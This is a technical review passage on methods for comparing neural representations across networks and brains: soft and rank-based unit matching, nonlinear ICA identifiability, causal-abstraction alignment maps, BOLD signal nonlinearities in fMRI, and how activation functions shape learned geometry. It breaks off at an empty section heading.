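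The number of recorded neurons also limits the reverse direction, in which neurons predict the model. Kazemian (2025), in the Stanford lecture slides *Model-Brain Mapping Methods*, points out that researchers can access all of a model's units but usually only a small sample of the brain's. Suppose that a brain area and a model share exactly the same 1,000 independent features, each with equal variance, and that an experiment records 168 neurons that each carry one of them. The neurons can explain at most 17% of the model's variance, even though the model and the brain area match perfectly. Two monkeys with similar numbers of recorded neurons would still predict each other equally well, so the balance between animals does not by itself rule out limited sampling as the explanation.

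Noise is also a problem when neurons are the predictors. Researchers routinely correct for noise in the responses they predict, as the Stanford group did for both mice and people, but noise in the predictors needs a different correction. If the neurons are independent and each one's noise variance is a quarter of its signal variance, the best possible $R^2$ falls from 1 to 0.8, even for a model with identical features. The group had no correction for this in its brain-to-model scores and calls the problem a major open challenge.

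## Comparisons that allow each unit its own monotone distortion

The Stanford methods correct for one activation function, known or estimated. A broader measure would be unaffected by any strictly monotone function applied to any unit, even if every unit had a different one. Such distortions reliably preserve only the order of a unit's responses to the stimuli, so the measure has to compare units by that order. The simplest way to do this is to pair individual units across the two systems.

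### Pairing individual units

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of a network based on AlexNet from different random starting weights. For two copies at a time, they correlated every unit in a layer of one with every unit in the same layer of the other, then paired the units in two ways. *One-to-one matching* gives each unit a different partner and maximises the total correlation. *Semi-matching* pairs each unit in the first network with the most correlated unit in the second, even if several units share that partner.

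In the first layer, semi-matched pairs had correlations from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. Semi-matching and one-to-one matching gave most well-matched units the same partner, but where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often much less correlated. Li and colleagues suggest that two networks may use different numbers of units for the same features. If one has six units for faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching leaves the sixth with an almost unrelated partner.

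Semi-matching avoids this problem but favours large networks. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, describe two three-unit networks with nothing in common and a third network that contains copies of all six units. Semi-matching scores each small network as a perfect match to the large one. Their alternative, *soft matching*, scores each as a 50% match, because half of the large network's units have no counterpart.

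Soft matching treats the pairing as a transport problem. Each of the $N_x$ units in the first system holds $1/N_x$ of some material, and each of the $N_y$ units in the second must receive $1/N_y$. If $P_{ij}$ is the amount that unit $i$ sends to unit $j$, and $c_{ij}$ is the Pearson correlation between them, the score is that of the best shipping plan:

$$s = \max_P \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,c_{ij}$$

Here is a made-up example in which network A has two units and network B has three. The entries are correlations.

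| | Unit B1 | Unit B2 | Unit B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Unit A2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

A1 and A2 each hold 1/2 of the material, and each unit of B must receive 1/3. In the best plan, A1 sends 1/3 to B1, A2 sends 1/3 to B3, and each sends its remaining 1/6 to B2. The score is 0.9/3 + 0.6/6 + 0.5/6 + 0.8/3 = 0.75. Semi-matching from A to B would give 0.85 because it ignores B2. When the two systems have the same number of units, splitting the material never raises the score, so soft matching reduces to one-to-one matching.

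### Ranks in place of activities

Pairing units does not by itself remove a monotone distortion. In the earlier population of independent normal units, each unit's best match in the rectified copy is its own rectified version, with a correlation of 0.856, so the soft matching score is also 0.856, the same as the Procrustes similarity. For the exponential copy with $\sigma = 2$, the soft matching score is only 0.27.

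The distortion can also produce wrong pairs, as in this example with four stimuli.

| Stimulus | Unit in network A | Distorted copy in network B | Different unit in network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1,000,000 | 3 |
| Pearson correlation with A | | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Spearman correlation with A | | 1 | 0.80 |

Spearman's correlation matches the unit in A to the right partner, while Pearson's does not. To use Spearman's correlation for a whole population, we can replace each unit's activities with their ranks across the stimuli and then run soft matching as usual. Applying a strictly increasing function to a unit's activities leaves their ranks unchanged, so it cannot change the score. This method differs from Spearman RSA, which ranks the distances between stimuli rather than each unit's activities.

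Ranks help less with ReLU, which is not strictly monotone. If ReLU sets a unit's activity to zero for a share $t$ of the stimuli, those stimuli tie for the lowest rank, and the Spearman correlation with the original unit is $\sqrt{1-t^3}$. With half the activities at zero, this is 0.94, compared with a Pearson correlation of 0.86. With 84% at zero, as happens when the mean input is −1, ranks raise the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.64. Most of the remaining mismatch comes from information that ReLU discards, which reordering or rescaling cannot restore.

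Li and colleagues repeated their matching with mutual information, another measure that ignores the shape of each unit's response, since it does not change when an invertible function is applied to either variable. They concluded that correlation was adequate because seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same. But all their networks had the same architecture, and so the same activation functions, which made matching units unlikely to differ by a monotone function. The result therefore does not show that correlation would be adequate for networks with different activation functions, or for a network and a brain.

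### The price of matching by rank

Unit matching is not invariant to rotation. If a random rotation mixes 1,000 independent normal units, each new unit has a correlation of only about 0.1 with its best match among the old ones. The matching score therefore drops to about 0.1, whether it uses raw values or ranks, while regression, CKA, Procrustes distance and RSA would all indicate a perfect match.

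Whether this is a fault depends on whether individual units matter. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, explain that neurons' tuning (how each one's response depends on the stimulus) determines the distances between activity patterns, but many different sets of tuned neurons produce the same distances. A measure that ignores rotation therefore cannot distinguish these sets.

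Khosla and Williams tested whether networks share more than the distances between their activity patterns. They took two trained image-recognition networks, gradually rotated the activity of one and computed the soft matching score at each step. The score fell steadily in early and late layers, for networks that differed in random seed, architecture or training images. So units are more alike across networks than arbitrary mixtures of them would be. Khosla and Williams suggest this is because activation functions such as ReLU act on each unit separately and so favour particular axes. This fits the theorem of Godfrey and colleagues on mixing units before an activation function. The units still don't match perfectly, as the stitching results showed.

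Ranking also discards information about distances. Suppose each neuron's response to a moving object is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the object's direction and the neuron's preferred direction. A second population has the same preferred directions, but its responses are an exponential function of the first population's, which makes the tuning much narrower. Rank-based matching gives the two populations a perfect score. Yet a weighted sum of the cosine responses cannot pick out vertical motion, because its values for upward and downward motion are always equal and opposite. A weighted sum of the narrowly tuned responses can, by adding the responses of neurons that prefer up and neurons that prefer down. Kriegeskorte and Wei point out that narrow tuning curves bend the set of activity patterns into more dimensions, which allows a linear readout to extract more information.

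### Sources recovered up to a monotone function

Independent component analysis (ICA) faces a version of the same problem. It tries to recover independent sources using only signals that mix them. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews when this is possible. If the mixing is linear and the sources are not normally distributed, the data determine the sources up to their order and scale. If the mixing can be any invertible nonlinear function and the samples have no order in time, the data do not determine the sources at all. Structure over time, or an additional observed variable that modulates the sources, makes recovery possible.

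Even then, most methods recover each source only up to its own invertible function. Applying such a function to each source keeps independent sources independent, and the mixing function can absorb the change. The shape of a source's distribution doesn't help either, because a suitable function can give a variable any distribution, as *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) points out. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) describes this ambiguity as the nonlinear counterpart of unknown order and scale in linear ICA. For signals that vary over time, *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) proves that the sources can be recovered up to their order and a monotone function of each.

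Researchers who test such methods on artificial data, where they know the true sources, therefore need a score that ignores these functions. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, match the common scores to the ambiguity that each one allows:

| Allowed difference from the true sources | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| Order and scale | One-to-one matching by Pearson correlation |
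| Order and an invertible function of each source | One-to-one matching by Spearman correlation |
| Any invertible linear map | $R^2$ of a linear regression |

One can also fit a flexible function that predicts each true source from the recovered ones, then check that each recovered source matters for only one true source. Decision trees work well here because they split each input at thresholds, so a strictly monotone change to an input has little effect.

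Matching scores can also be misleadingly high. Joshi and colleagues found scores of up to 0.97 for representations that mixed the true sources together, when the sources were strongly correlated. Small samples also inflate scores, even for random numbers, by an amount of order $\sqrt{2\ln m/n}$ for $m$ candidate units and $n$ samples. With 1,000 units and 100 stimuli, this is about 0.37. Both problems matter for neural recordings, which often have many correlated units and few stimuli.

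### Why one measure cannot ignore both kinds of change

The table has no score that allows both any linear map and any function of each unit. A measure that is exactly invariant to both kinds of change gives nearly every representation the same score, so it would be of little use for comparing networks whose units are mixed and then distorted.

The reason is that invariant changes can be repeated. If neither a linear map nor a monotone function on each unit changes the score, then alternating the two any number of times doesn't change it either. Such a sequence is a deep network with the same number of units in every layer. Duan, Li and colleagues (2022) note in *Vanilla Feedforward Neural Networks as a Discretization of Dynamic Systems* that such a network is reversible if its weight matrices are invertible and its activation function is continuous and strictly monotone. Even a reversible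 network can rearrange the stimuli drastically.

The example below has three stimuli and two units. Each cell gives the responses of units 1 and 2.

| Stimulus | Original | After a monotone function on unit 1 | After subtracting twice unit 2 from unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | −2, 1 |
| B | 2, 2 | 1, 2 | −3, 2 |
| C | 3, 3 | 10, 3 | 4, 3 |

Both units originally rank the stimuli A, B, C. A monotone function cannot change that order, and a linear map cannot put A in the middle because the three patterns lie on a straight line with B between the other two. Applying one monotone function and then one invertible linear map puts A in the middle for unit 1, which now ranks the stimuli B, A, C.

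The same trick works for any number of stimuli. Let $X$ and $Y$ be two representations of the same stimuli, each with the same number of units (at least two). Suppose that each stimulus has a different pattern from every other stimulus within each representation.

1. Rotate $X$ so that no two stimuli tie on any unit. Almost any rotation will do this. Rotate $Y$ in the same way to obtain $Y'$.
2. Find two stimuli that are neighbours in unit 1's ranking but in the opposite order in $Y'$. Apply a strictly monotone function to unit 1 that brings these two close together and moves the others far away.
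3. Add a small multiple of unit 2 to unit 1, with whichever sign reverses the two neighbours. The other stimuli are too far apart to change places.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until unit 1 ranks all the stimuli as in $Y'$. Then do the same for each of the other units, using any other unit as the helper.
5. Every unit now has the right order, so a strictly monotone function on each one can give it exactly the values in $Y'$. Undo the rotation of $Y$ to obtain $Y$ itself.

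No step changes the measure's value, so $s(X,Z) = s(Y,Z)$ for any third representation $Z$. If $Z$ is $Y$, then $X$ matches $Y$ as well as $Y$ matches itself. Kornblith and colleagues' theorem about linear maps gives the same result only when there are at least as many units as stimuli, but if monotone functions are also allowed, two units are enough even for a million stimuli.

The same problem arises for a measure that is invariant only to rotations (including reflections) and unit-wise monotone functions. Rescaling a unit by a positive number is a monotone function, and the singular value decomposition factors any invertible linear map into a rotation, a positive rescaling of each unit and another rotation. Such a measure is therefore invariant to every invertible linear map. So we cannot repair CKA, Procrustes distance or RSA by making them exactly invariant to monotone distortion while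 keeping their invariance to rotation.

A measure can give everything the same score even if it doesn't ignore every monotone function. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Interpolation, Approximation and Controllability of Deep Neural Networks*, studied an idealised residual network in which activity patterns move continuously instead of jumping from layer to layer. They proved that, with almost any nonlinear activation function, such a network can move any finite set of distinct patterns exactly to any other in two or more dimensions. Duan and colleagues proved that an ordinary network of the same width can approximate these movements as closely as desired using only leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative inputs by a fixed factor. *Minimum Width for Deep, Narrow MLP* (2023) proves a related result, that leaky ReLU combined with scaling and shifts can approximate any increasing function. So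 a measure that ignores linear maps, shifts and leaky ReLU gives everything the same score, as long as small changes in activity cause only small changes in the score.

The conditions leave some exceptions. With a single unit, linear maps and monotone functions can only preserve or reverse the order of the stimuli, so the measure could still compare orders. If two stimuli have identical patterns, the patterns stay identical, so the measure could also detect which stimuli a representation fails to distinguish. If the stimuli form a continuous set, continuous and reversible steps preserve its topology, so they cannot turn a ring of activity patterns into a line. But with a finite number of stimuli and no further assumptions, the data do not determine whether the underlying set is a ring or a line.

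### Unrestricted maps in interpretability

The same problem affects attempts to identify a network's algorithm. In *causal abstraction*, researchers propose an algorithm with intermediate variables and look for those variables inside the network. They replace part of the network's activity for one input with the corresponding part for another, then check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Before the replacement, an *alignment map* converts the activity into coordinates that separate the variables. Most studies allow only linear maps.

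Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. The theorem has five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable.
- Different inputs produce different activity at every layer.
- Some pattern of activity at every layer can produce each possible output.
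- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second condition corresponds to the requirement above that no two stimuli have identical patterns. The proof constructs a map using complete knowledge of the network and its activity, which amounts to extreme overfitting. It does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

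Sutter and colleagues therefore also trained maps. In one task, language models had to predict the recipient's name from a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The models had between 31 million and 410 million parameters, and only the larger ones learned the task. With a nonlinear map, the proposed algorithm predicted the effects of the replacements perfectly even in models with random weights. For the largest model, an eight-layer map worked almost perfectly throughout training, whereas the success of a linear map rose roughly with the model's own performance.

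These scores came from held-out sentences, so testing on new data does not always reveal that a map is too flexible. The nonlinear map did fail a harder test, in which the training and test sentences used different names. Practical maps are also less powerful than those the theorem allows. In a simpler task about whether pairs of vectors were equal, one proposed algorithm stayed at about 50% accuracy with every kind of map, probably because the nonlinear map was too small.

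In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that a flexible mapping between networks and brains can hide important differences as well as reveal real similarities. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a mapping's accuracy against its complexity without assuming something about how networks encode information.

### Restricting the freedom

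Knowing the activation function supplies such an assumption. The Zippering Transform has the form $\sigma M \sigma^{-1}$, where $\sigma$ is the known activation function and $M$ is a linear map. Doing it twice with different linear maps gives

$$\sigma M_2 \sigma^{-1}\,\sigma M_1 \sigma^{-1} = \sigma M_2 M_1 \sigma^{-1}$$

The two activation functions in the middle cancel, leaving another transformation of the same form. Repeating such transformations therefore adds no flexibility, and the method has only as much freedom as linear regression between the pre-activations. The method avoids the argument above because $\sigma$ always appears together with its inverse. If the measure also ignored linear maps of the outputs, the functions would no longer cancel, and the argument would apply.

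Another solution is to allow a different type of transformation in each system. A measure could test whether, for each target unit, some weighted sum of the source units puts the stimuli in the same order. It would ignore linear maps of the source and monotone functions of the target, but neither system would be allowed both, so the two types of transformation could not be chained. In the three-stimulus example, no weighted sum of the original units could predict a target unit that ranks A in the middle. As with regression, the result would depend on which system is the source, and the measure would need far fewer source units than stimuli.

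A comparison can also be approximately unaffected by both monotone distortion and rotation. Ranking each unit's activities and then running an ordinary regression on the ranks removes strictly monotone distortion exactly. If the original activity is normally distributed, a rotation has only a small effect, because the ranks are close to a linear function of the activity. The table gives approximate scores for copies of 1,000 independent normal units, with unlimited stimuli.

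| Copy | Soft matching, Pearson | Soft matching, ranks | Regression $R^2$ | Regression $R^2$ on ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential with $\sigma = 2$ | 0.27 | 1 | 0.07 | 1 |
| ReLU | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Random rotation | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Random rotation, then exponential | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.91 |

Replacing the ranks with the corresponding values of a normal distribution would raise the 0.91 to 1 in both rows, because this would exactly recover the normally distributed activity. This does not contradict the composition argument, because the invariance to rotation holds only when every mixture of units is normally distributed. Like the approximate Zippering Transform, this correction would remove real features of any activity that was not originally normally distributed.

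## fMRI patterns as a distorted record of neural activity

A recording method can add its own nonlinear function to any that the neurons apply. Functional MRI measures the BOLD (blood-oxygen-level-dependent) signal rather than neural firing. This signal reflects how much deoxygenated haemoglobin the tissue contains. Active tissue uses more oxygen, but blood flow usually rises by more than the tissue needs, which washes out deoxygenated haemoglobin and raises the signal.

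Simple models of the BOLD signal include a maximum, often interpreted as the level at which no deoxygenated haemoglobin remains (*A New Functional MRI Approach for Investigating Modulations of Brain Oxygen Metabolism*). In the simulations of *Modeling the relationship between neuronal activity and the BOLD signal*, the signal rose linearly with neural activity for about three quarters of its range and then levelled off.

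Voxels that are already active would reach the ceiling first. In a made-up example with two voxels, neural activity $x$ produces a signal of $10x/(10+x)$, so the signal can never exceed 10. Fast pressing multiplies neural activity in both voxels by ten. Each cell gives the values for voxels 1 and 2.

| Finger | Neural activity, slow | Signal, slow | Neural activity, fast | Signal, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
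| Thumb | 4, 1 | 2.9, 0.9 | 40, 10 | 8.0, 5.0 |
| Index | 2, 1 | 1.7, 0.9 | 20, 10 | 6.7, 5.0 |
| Middle | 2, 2 | 1.7, 1.7 | 20, 20 | 6.7, 6.7 |

In the neural activity, the distance between the thumb and index finger patterns is twice the distance between the middle and index finger patterns at both speeds. In the fMRI signal, it is 1.6 times as large at the slow speed but 0.8 times as large at the fast speed. The order of the two distances reverses at the fast speed, although the neural code has only become stronger.

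### Five fingers at four speeds

Arbuckle, Yokoi and colleagues (2018), in *Stability of representational geometry across a wide range of fMRI activity levels*, looked for this effect in real recordings. They compare it to the loss of detail in the bright parts of an over-exposed photograph. Eight people in a 7-tesla scanner pressed one finger at a time on a keyboard. They made 2, 4, 8 or 16 presses in the six-second pressing phase of each trial (roughly 0.3 to 2.6 per second), with about the same force at every rate. A coloured letter flashed on the screen to pace each press. Each finger had its own letter, and the group chose the letters so that the similarities between letters would differ from those between fingers. The same trials could therefore test the motor cortex (M1), the touch cortex (S1) and the early visual cortex (V1 and V2).

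For each rate, the group computed the ten distances between the patterns for the five fingers. They used the *crossnobis* distance, short for cross-validated Mahalanobis distance:

$$d^2_{ij} = (x_i - x_j)_A^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x_i - x_j)_B$$

Here $x_i$ is the pattern for finger $i$, $A$ and $B$ are separate parts of the data, and $\Sigma$ describes how noise varies and correlates across voxels. An ordinary squared distance multiplies a noisy difference by itself, so noise biases it upward. The crossnobis distance multiplies the difference measured in $A$ by the difference measured in $B$. The noise in the two is independent, so the errors cancel on average. If two fingers produce the same pattern, the expected distance is zero, though single estimates can be negative. Ratios between distances are meaningful because zero corresponds to no difference between patterns.

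To compare two rates, the group correlated the ten distances at one rate, $a_k$, with the ten at the other, $b_k$, without subtracting their means:

$$r = \frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2\,\sum_k b_k^2}}$$

Noise keeps this correlation below 1 even if the true distances are proportional. The group therefore estimated a noise ceiling, the correlation expected if the two rates differed only by noise. They correlated odd with even scanning runs at each rate and took the geometric mean of the two correlations. Correlations of 0.95 and 0.91, for instance, would give a ceiling of 0.93.

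Average activity in M1 and S1 rose about fivefold from the slowest rate to the fastest. The distances grew too, but their proportions hardly changed. The average correlation between rates was 0.92 in M1 and 0.94 in S1, and correlations fell short of the noise ceiling by an average of 0.027. Two of the twelve comparisons in these areas fell significantly short, 0.3 versus 1.3 presses per second in M1 and 0.6 versus 2.6 in S1. The comparison between the slowest and fastest rates, where saturation should have the largest effect, did not fall significantly short in either area.

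The visual cortex provided a weaker test because its activity rose less and its patterns at the two lower rates were too unreliable to compare. The correlation between its patterns at the two higher rates was 0.9.

### How much distortion the result rules out

The group assumed that the experiment varied overall activity without changing the neural code. They reasoned that each press evokes roughly the same neural pattern, so more presses multiply the whole pattern by some factor, which need not be proportional to the number of presses. In six of the eight people, the signal in M1 followed the logarithm of the pressing rate better than the rate itself. The group attributes this curve to neural activity, because earlier recordings showed that neurons respond less to each tap in a rapid series.

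Two animal studies make that explanation plausible. *A Network Architecture for Bidirectional Neurovascular Coupling in Rat Whisker Barrel Cortex* describes an experiment in which neural activity levelled off as stimulation grew stronger while the blood response kept rising. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Asymmetric Blood Oxygenation Level Dependent Responses in Somatosensory Cortex*, vibrated the fingertips of two anaesthetised squirrel monkeys. The BOLD signal in the touch cortex levelled off for long stimuli, and a pause in the vibration lowered the signal less than a vibration of the same length raised it. Spiking at the same sites was also nonlinear and asymmetric, so the blood response was not the only source of the nonlinearity.

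The assumption about presses would have mattered more if the distances had changed, because either the neurons or the blood supply could have caused the change. The distances could have stayed stable with a false assumption only if a change in the neural patterns cancelled a distortion in the signal at all four rates, which is unlikely.

A more serious limitation is that the correlation is computed without subtracting the means. Because all the distances are positive, even rather different sets of them then correlate highly. In the two-voxel example, the squared distances at the slow and fast speeds have a correlation of 0.93 by this formula, despite the reversed order, whereas Pearson's correlation is 0.54 and Spearman's is 0.5. A shortfall of 0.027 therefore rules out severe saturation but not a moderate change in some ratios. The significance tests add little reassurance, because the group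 used a sign test, which with eight people can detect a shortfall only if at least seven of them fall below the ceiling.

The example also shows that RSA can detect saturation, even though the distances were stable in this experiment. A strong distortion would have changed them, but there was little distortion over this range of activity.

Some distortions would pass the test perfectly, however. Suppose the signal is the square root of neural activity. Multiplying all the activity by ten then multiplies every voxel's signal by 3.2, and all the distances keep their proportions. Yet the proportions are wrong at every rate. In the two-voxel example, the thumb would always be 1.4 times as far from the index finger as the middle finger is, when the true figure is 2. The three-unit example given earlier for RSA is worse, because there the square root completely reverses the order of the distances,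 and it would do so identically at every level of activity. The same holds for any power function, $x^p$. (A logarithm would pass too, but the distances would then not grow with activity, as they did in M1 and S1.)

The fMRI signal may grow as the square root of neural activity. Bao, Purington and Tjan (2015), in *Using an achiasmic human visual system to quantify the relationship*, studied a man whose optic nerves do not cross. Each point in his early visual cortex contains two intermingled groups of neurons that respond to mirror-image places in the visual field. The two groups share a blood supply but do not appear to interact, so showing the same pattern in both places should double the neural activity, whatever its exact level. The fMRI signal increased by much less than a factor of two, and across several contrasts it followed roughly the 0.5 power of neural activity. The curve was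 the same for one-second and six-second stimuli, so saturation during long stimulation does not explain it. The direct evidence comes from one person, but the team found that the same law reconciled twelve other fMRI studies with recordings from single neurons in other primates.

The finger data suggest a curve milder than a square root in the motor cortex. Under a square-root law, a fivefold rise in signal would require a 25-fold rise in neural activity, but the number of presses rose only eightfold, and neurons respond less to each press at high rates. If a press evokes no more activity at the fast rate than at the slow one, the exponent must be at least $\ln 5/\ln 8$, or 0.77. At that value, a true ratio of 2 in the two-voxel example would appear as 1.7. The bound is rough because the fivefold rise is approximate and every voxel is assumed to follow the same power law, but it limits a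 distortion that the correlations between rates could not detect.

### When the signal does not preserve order

A monotone distortion keeps a voxel's responses in the right order, but recent measurements cast doubt on whether the BOLD signal preserves this order in parts of the cortex. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, measured the BOLD signal and oxygen use in 40 people. In about 40% of the voxels where a task changed the signal significantly, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction.

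Inverting a voxel's response to every stimulus would leave all distances unchanged, because it only flips the sign of one column. But whether the response is inverted can depend on the task. Epp and colleagues examined voxels whose signal rose when people recalled events from their lives and fell when they did arithmetic, both compared with a control task.

| Task | Change in BOLD signal | Change in oxygen use |
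|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | −0.29% | +1.7% |
| Control | 0 | 0 |
| Recall | +0.32% | +3.5% |

Oxygen use was lowest in the control task, but the signal was lowest during arithmetic, so no monotone function can turn one order into the other. However, oxygen use is only a proxy for neural activity. The conflicts were also most common in the default mode network, a set of regions whose signal typically falls during demanding tasks. Averaged over whole regions, signal and oxygen use did rise together. The finding is therefore a bigger problem for comparisons that include negative responses than for the finger experiment, where activity rose above rest.

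Pooling within voxels can also reorder distances, even if the signal is linear. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2016), in *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements*, describe images with a bar in the left half, the right half or both, each either horizontal or vertical. Separate neurons in V1 respond to the two orientations, so two images whose bars differ in orientation on both sides produce neural patterns as distinct as those of any pair. But neurons for both orientations lie close together, and a voxel sums their activity, so the two images produce nearly the same fMRI pattern. For this set of images, the distances between voxel patterns should correlate negatively with those between neural patterns.

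### Input and output

Even an undistorted BOLD signal would not be a record of spikes, because neurons use much of their energy to process the signals they receive. *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations*, a review of fMRI methods, reports that BOLD correlates more strongly with local field potentials, which largely reflect synaptic activity, than with spiking, and that suppressing spikes can leave the BOLD signal unchanged. So fMRI roughly measures a region's input and internal processing rather than the output that electrodes record.

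The consequences for RSA can be large, as Arbuckle, Weiler and colleagues (2020), members of the same group, found in *Structure of population activity in primary motor cortex*. They scanned nine people who bent or straightened one finger at a time against a fixed key, and reanalysed spikes recorded from M1 in two monkeys trained on an equivalent task. To compare the two methods, they divided the average dissimilarity between the two movement directions of the same finger by the average dissimilarity between different fingers for each.

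| Measurement | Direction dissimilarity ÷ finger dissimilarity |
|---|---|
| Human fMRI, M1 | 0.30 |
| Monkey C, spikes in M1 | 1.17 |
| Monkey G, spikes in M1 | 1.03 |
| Human muscle activity | 0.98 |

Bending and straightening the same finger produced similar fMRI patterns, but the spiking patterns differed about as much as those for movements of two different fingers. The group's explanation is that neurons for the two directions receive similar input from the finger and communicate closely, but send different commands to the muscles.

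Pooling is an alternative explanation if neurons for the two directions are more finely intermixed than neurons for different fingers. Two voxels could typically be 4.6 millimetres apart and still share a finger preference, and 6.6 millimetres apart and still share a direction preference. The difference was not significant, so it does not support the pooling explanation. Finer mixing within voxels is still possible, as are differences between species or effects of the monkeys' long training.

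The stability across pressing rates is therefore limited evidence about the underlying neural activity, since fMRI distances can keep their proportions as activity rises fivefold and still differ greatly from the distances between spiking patterns. This result is also another reason for caution about the missing effect of the activation function in human fMRI, because that effect would be hard to detect in a signal dominated by input.

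### Choosing between ranks and ratios

Arbuckle, Yokoi and colleagues conclude from their stable distances that researchers can compare the ratios of distances instead of only their ranks. Ratios contain more information than ranks. Suppose the measured squared distances for three pairs of fingers are 1, 2 and 3. One model predicts exactly these values, and another predicts 11, 12 and 13, which are almost equal. Spearman and Pearson correlations give both models a perfect score. The correlation without mean subtraction gives the right model 1 and the wrong one 0.95.

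Using ratios requires a reliable zero point, which the crossnobis distance provides through cross-validation. With ordinary squared distances, noise adds a positive amount to every distance, so the wrong model above could fit best just because the recording is noisy. The rank order of the distances is preserved as long as noise adds the same amount to each. If some conditions are noisier than others, even the order can be wrong, so ranking also needs cross-validated distances.

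The finger experiment best supports using ratios when both sets of distances come from fMRI and differ mainly in overall activity, as when one region responds more strongly under attention. A power law would then distort both sets in the same way. The experiment gives weaker support for using ratios to compare fMRI with a neural network or with spikes, because only the fMRI data are measured through blood flow. Comparing ranks is safer in those cases, but it does not correct for saturation that reorders distances, for pooling, or for the difference between input and output.

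A researcher can also apply the suspected distortion to the model. For a comparison with M1, this could mean averaging groups of neighbouring units, raising the averages to powers between 0.77 and 1, and then computing the model's distances. If the same model performs best at every power, the exact shape of the curve does not affect the conclusion. If the best model changes with the power, the researcher has to estimate the curve along with the model. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes how to do this without favouring models just for being flexible, by fitting such parameters on some stimuli and people and scoring the model on others.

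## Networks trained with different activation functions

In the two-seed experiments, both networks used the same activation function. Two networks can also use different ones, such as ReLU in one and tanh (the hyperbolic tangent), a strictly monotone S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, in the other. The difference between these networks is another unit-wise monotone distortion only if someone swaps the function after training.

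A swap leaves the pre-activations unchanged, and the earlier calculation for independent normal units applies. The CKA between the pre-activations and their tanh copy is 0.93, and with their ReLU copy it is 0.73. The CKA between the two copies is 0.68.

If the networks have different activation functions from the start, they also learn different weights, because each weight update depends on the slope of the activation function. Their pre-activations then differ too, so undoing the activation functions doesn't make the networks match.

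### Four clusters and two labels

Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry*, studied this effect in a network with one hidden layer. They drew four random points as cluster centres and added Gaussian noise to them to generate the inputs. The network had to give one label to inputs from two of the clusters and the other label to the rest. They fixed the output weights at 1 or −1 and trained only the weights into the hidden layer, although training both sets of weights gave much the same results. They repeated the simulation with 20 networks.

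They scored each hidden layer $Z$ against the inputs $X$ and the labels $Y$:

$$\text{input alignment} = \mathrm{CKA}(Z, X), \qquad \text{target alignment} = \mathrm{CKA}(Z, Y)$$

To interpret these scores, suppose the four cluster centres are equally far apart. Their positions then vary equally along three perpendicular directions. One separates the two labels, and the other two separate clusters that share a label. A hidden layer can stretch the label direction relative to the other two.

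| Variance along the label direction, relative to each of the others | Input alignment | Target alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same geometry as the inputs) | 1 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Unlimited (only the label remains) | 0.58 | 1 |

Tanh and ReLU networks both learned the task, but during training the tanh networks moved towards the bottom of this table while the ReLU networks stayed nearer the top. Alleman and colleagues also tested whether a linear classifier could divide the four clusters into pairs in ways the networks had not learned. This became easier during training in the ReLU networks and harder in the tanh networks.

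### How the slope steers learning

The explanation lies in the weight update. If $w$ holds the input weights of one hidden unit and $f'$ is the slope of its activation function, each step of training changes the weights in proportion to

$$\Delta w = \sum_i \epsilon_i\, f'(w^\top x_i)\, x_i$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is the network's error on input $x_i$ multiplied by the unit's output weight. An input that lands where the function is flat has a slope near zero and contributes almost nothing.

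This made-up example uses a unit with an output weight of 1. The four inputs are perpendicular and have length one, and the errors are all the same size. The last two columns give the direction and relative size of the change in the unit's pre-activation.

| Input | Label | Pre-activation | Change with ReLU | Change with tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.5 | +1 | +0.18 |
| B | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.79 |
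| C | 0 | −1.0 | 0 | −0.42 |
| D | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.92 |

With ReLU, only A is above the threshold, so the unit responds more and more to A and never develops a response to B. A unit that happened to respond more to B at the start would specialise in B. Together, such units encode both the label and the cluster the input came from.

With tanh, A is already on the flat part of the curve, so B catches up. After many steps, the unit's output is close to 1 for A and B and close to −1 for C and D. The difference between A and B has largely disappeared from the unit's output, and in its input it has shrunk relative to the difference between the classes. If a unit's inputs for A and B become equal, no function applied to that unit can separate them again, so the two trained networks differ by more than a unit-wise distortion.

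Unlike ReLU, tanh is symmetric around zero, where training starts, and flattens at both ends. Either difference could matter. To find out which one makes tanh networks behave differently from ReLU networks, Alleman and colleagues capped ReLU at 1, so it flattened at both ends but kept its corner at zero. Networks with this function behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. Shifting ReLU so it was straight around zero had only a modest effect. Flattening at both ends is therefore the main cause.

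### The XOR exception

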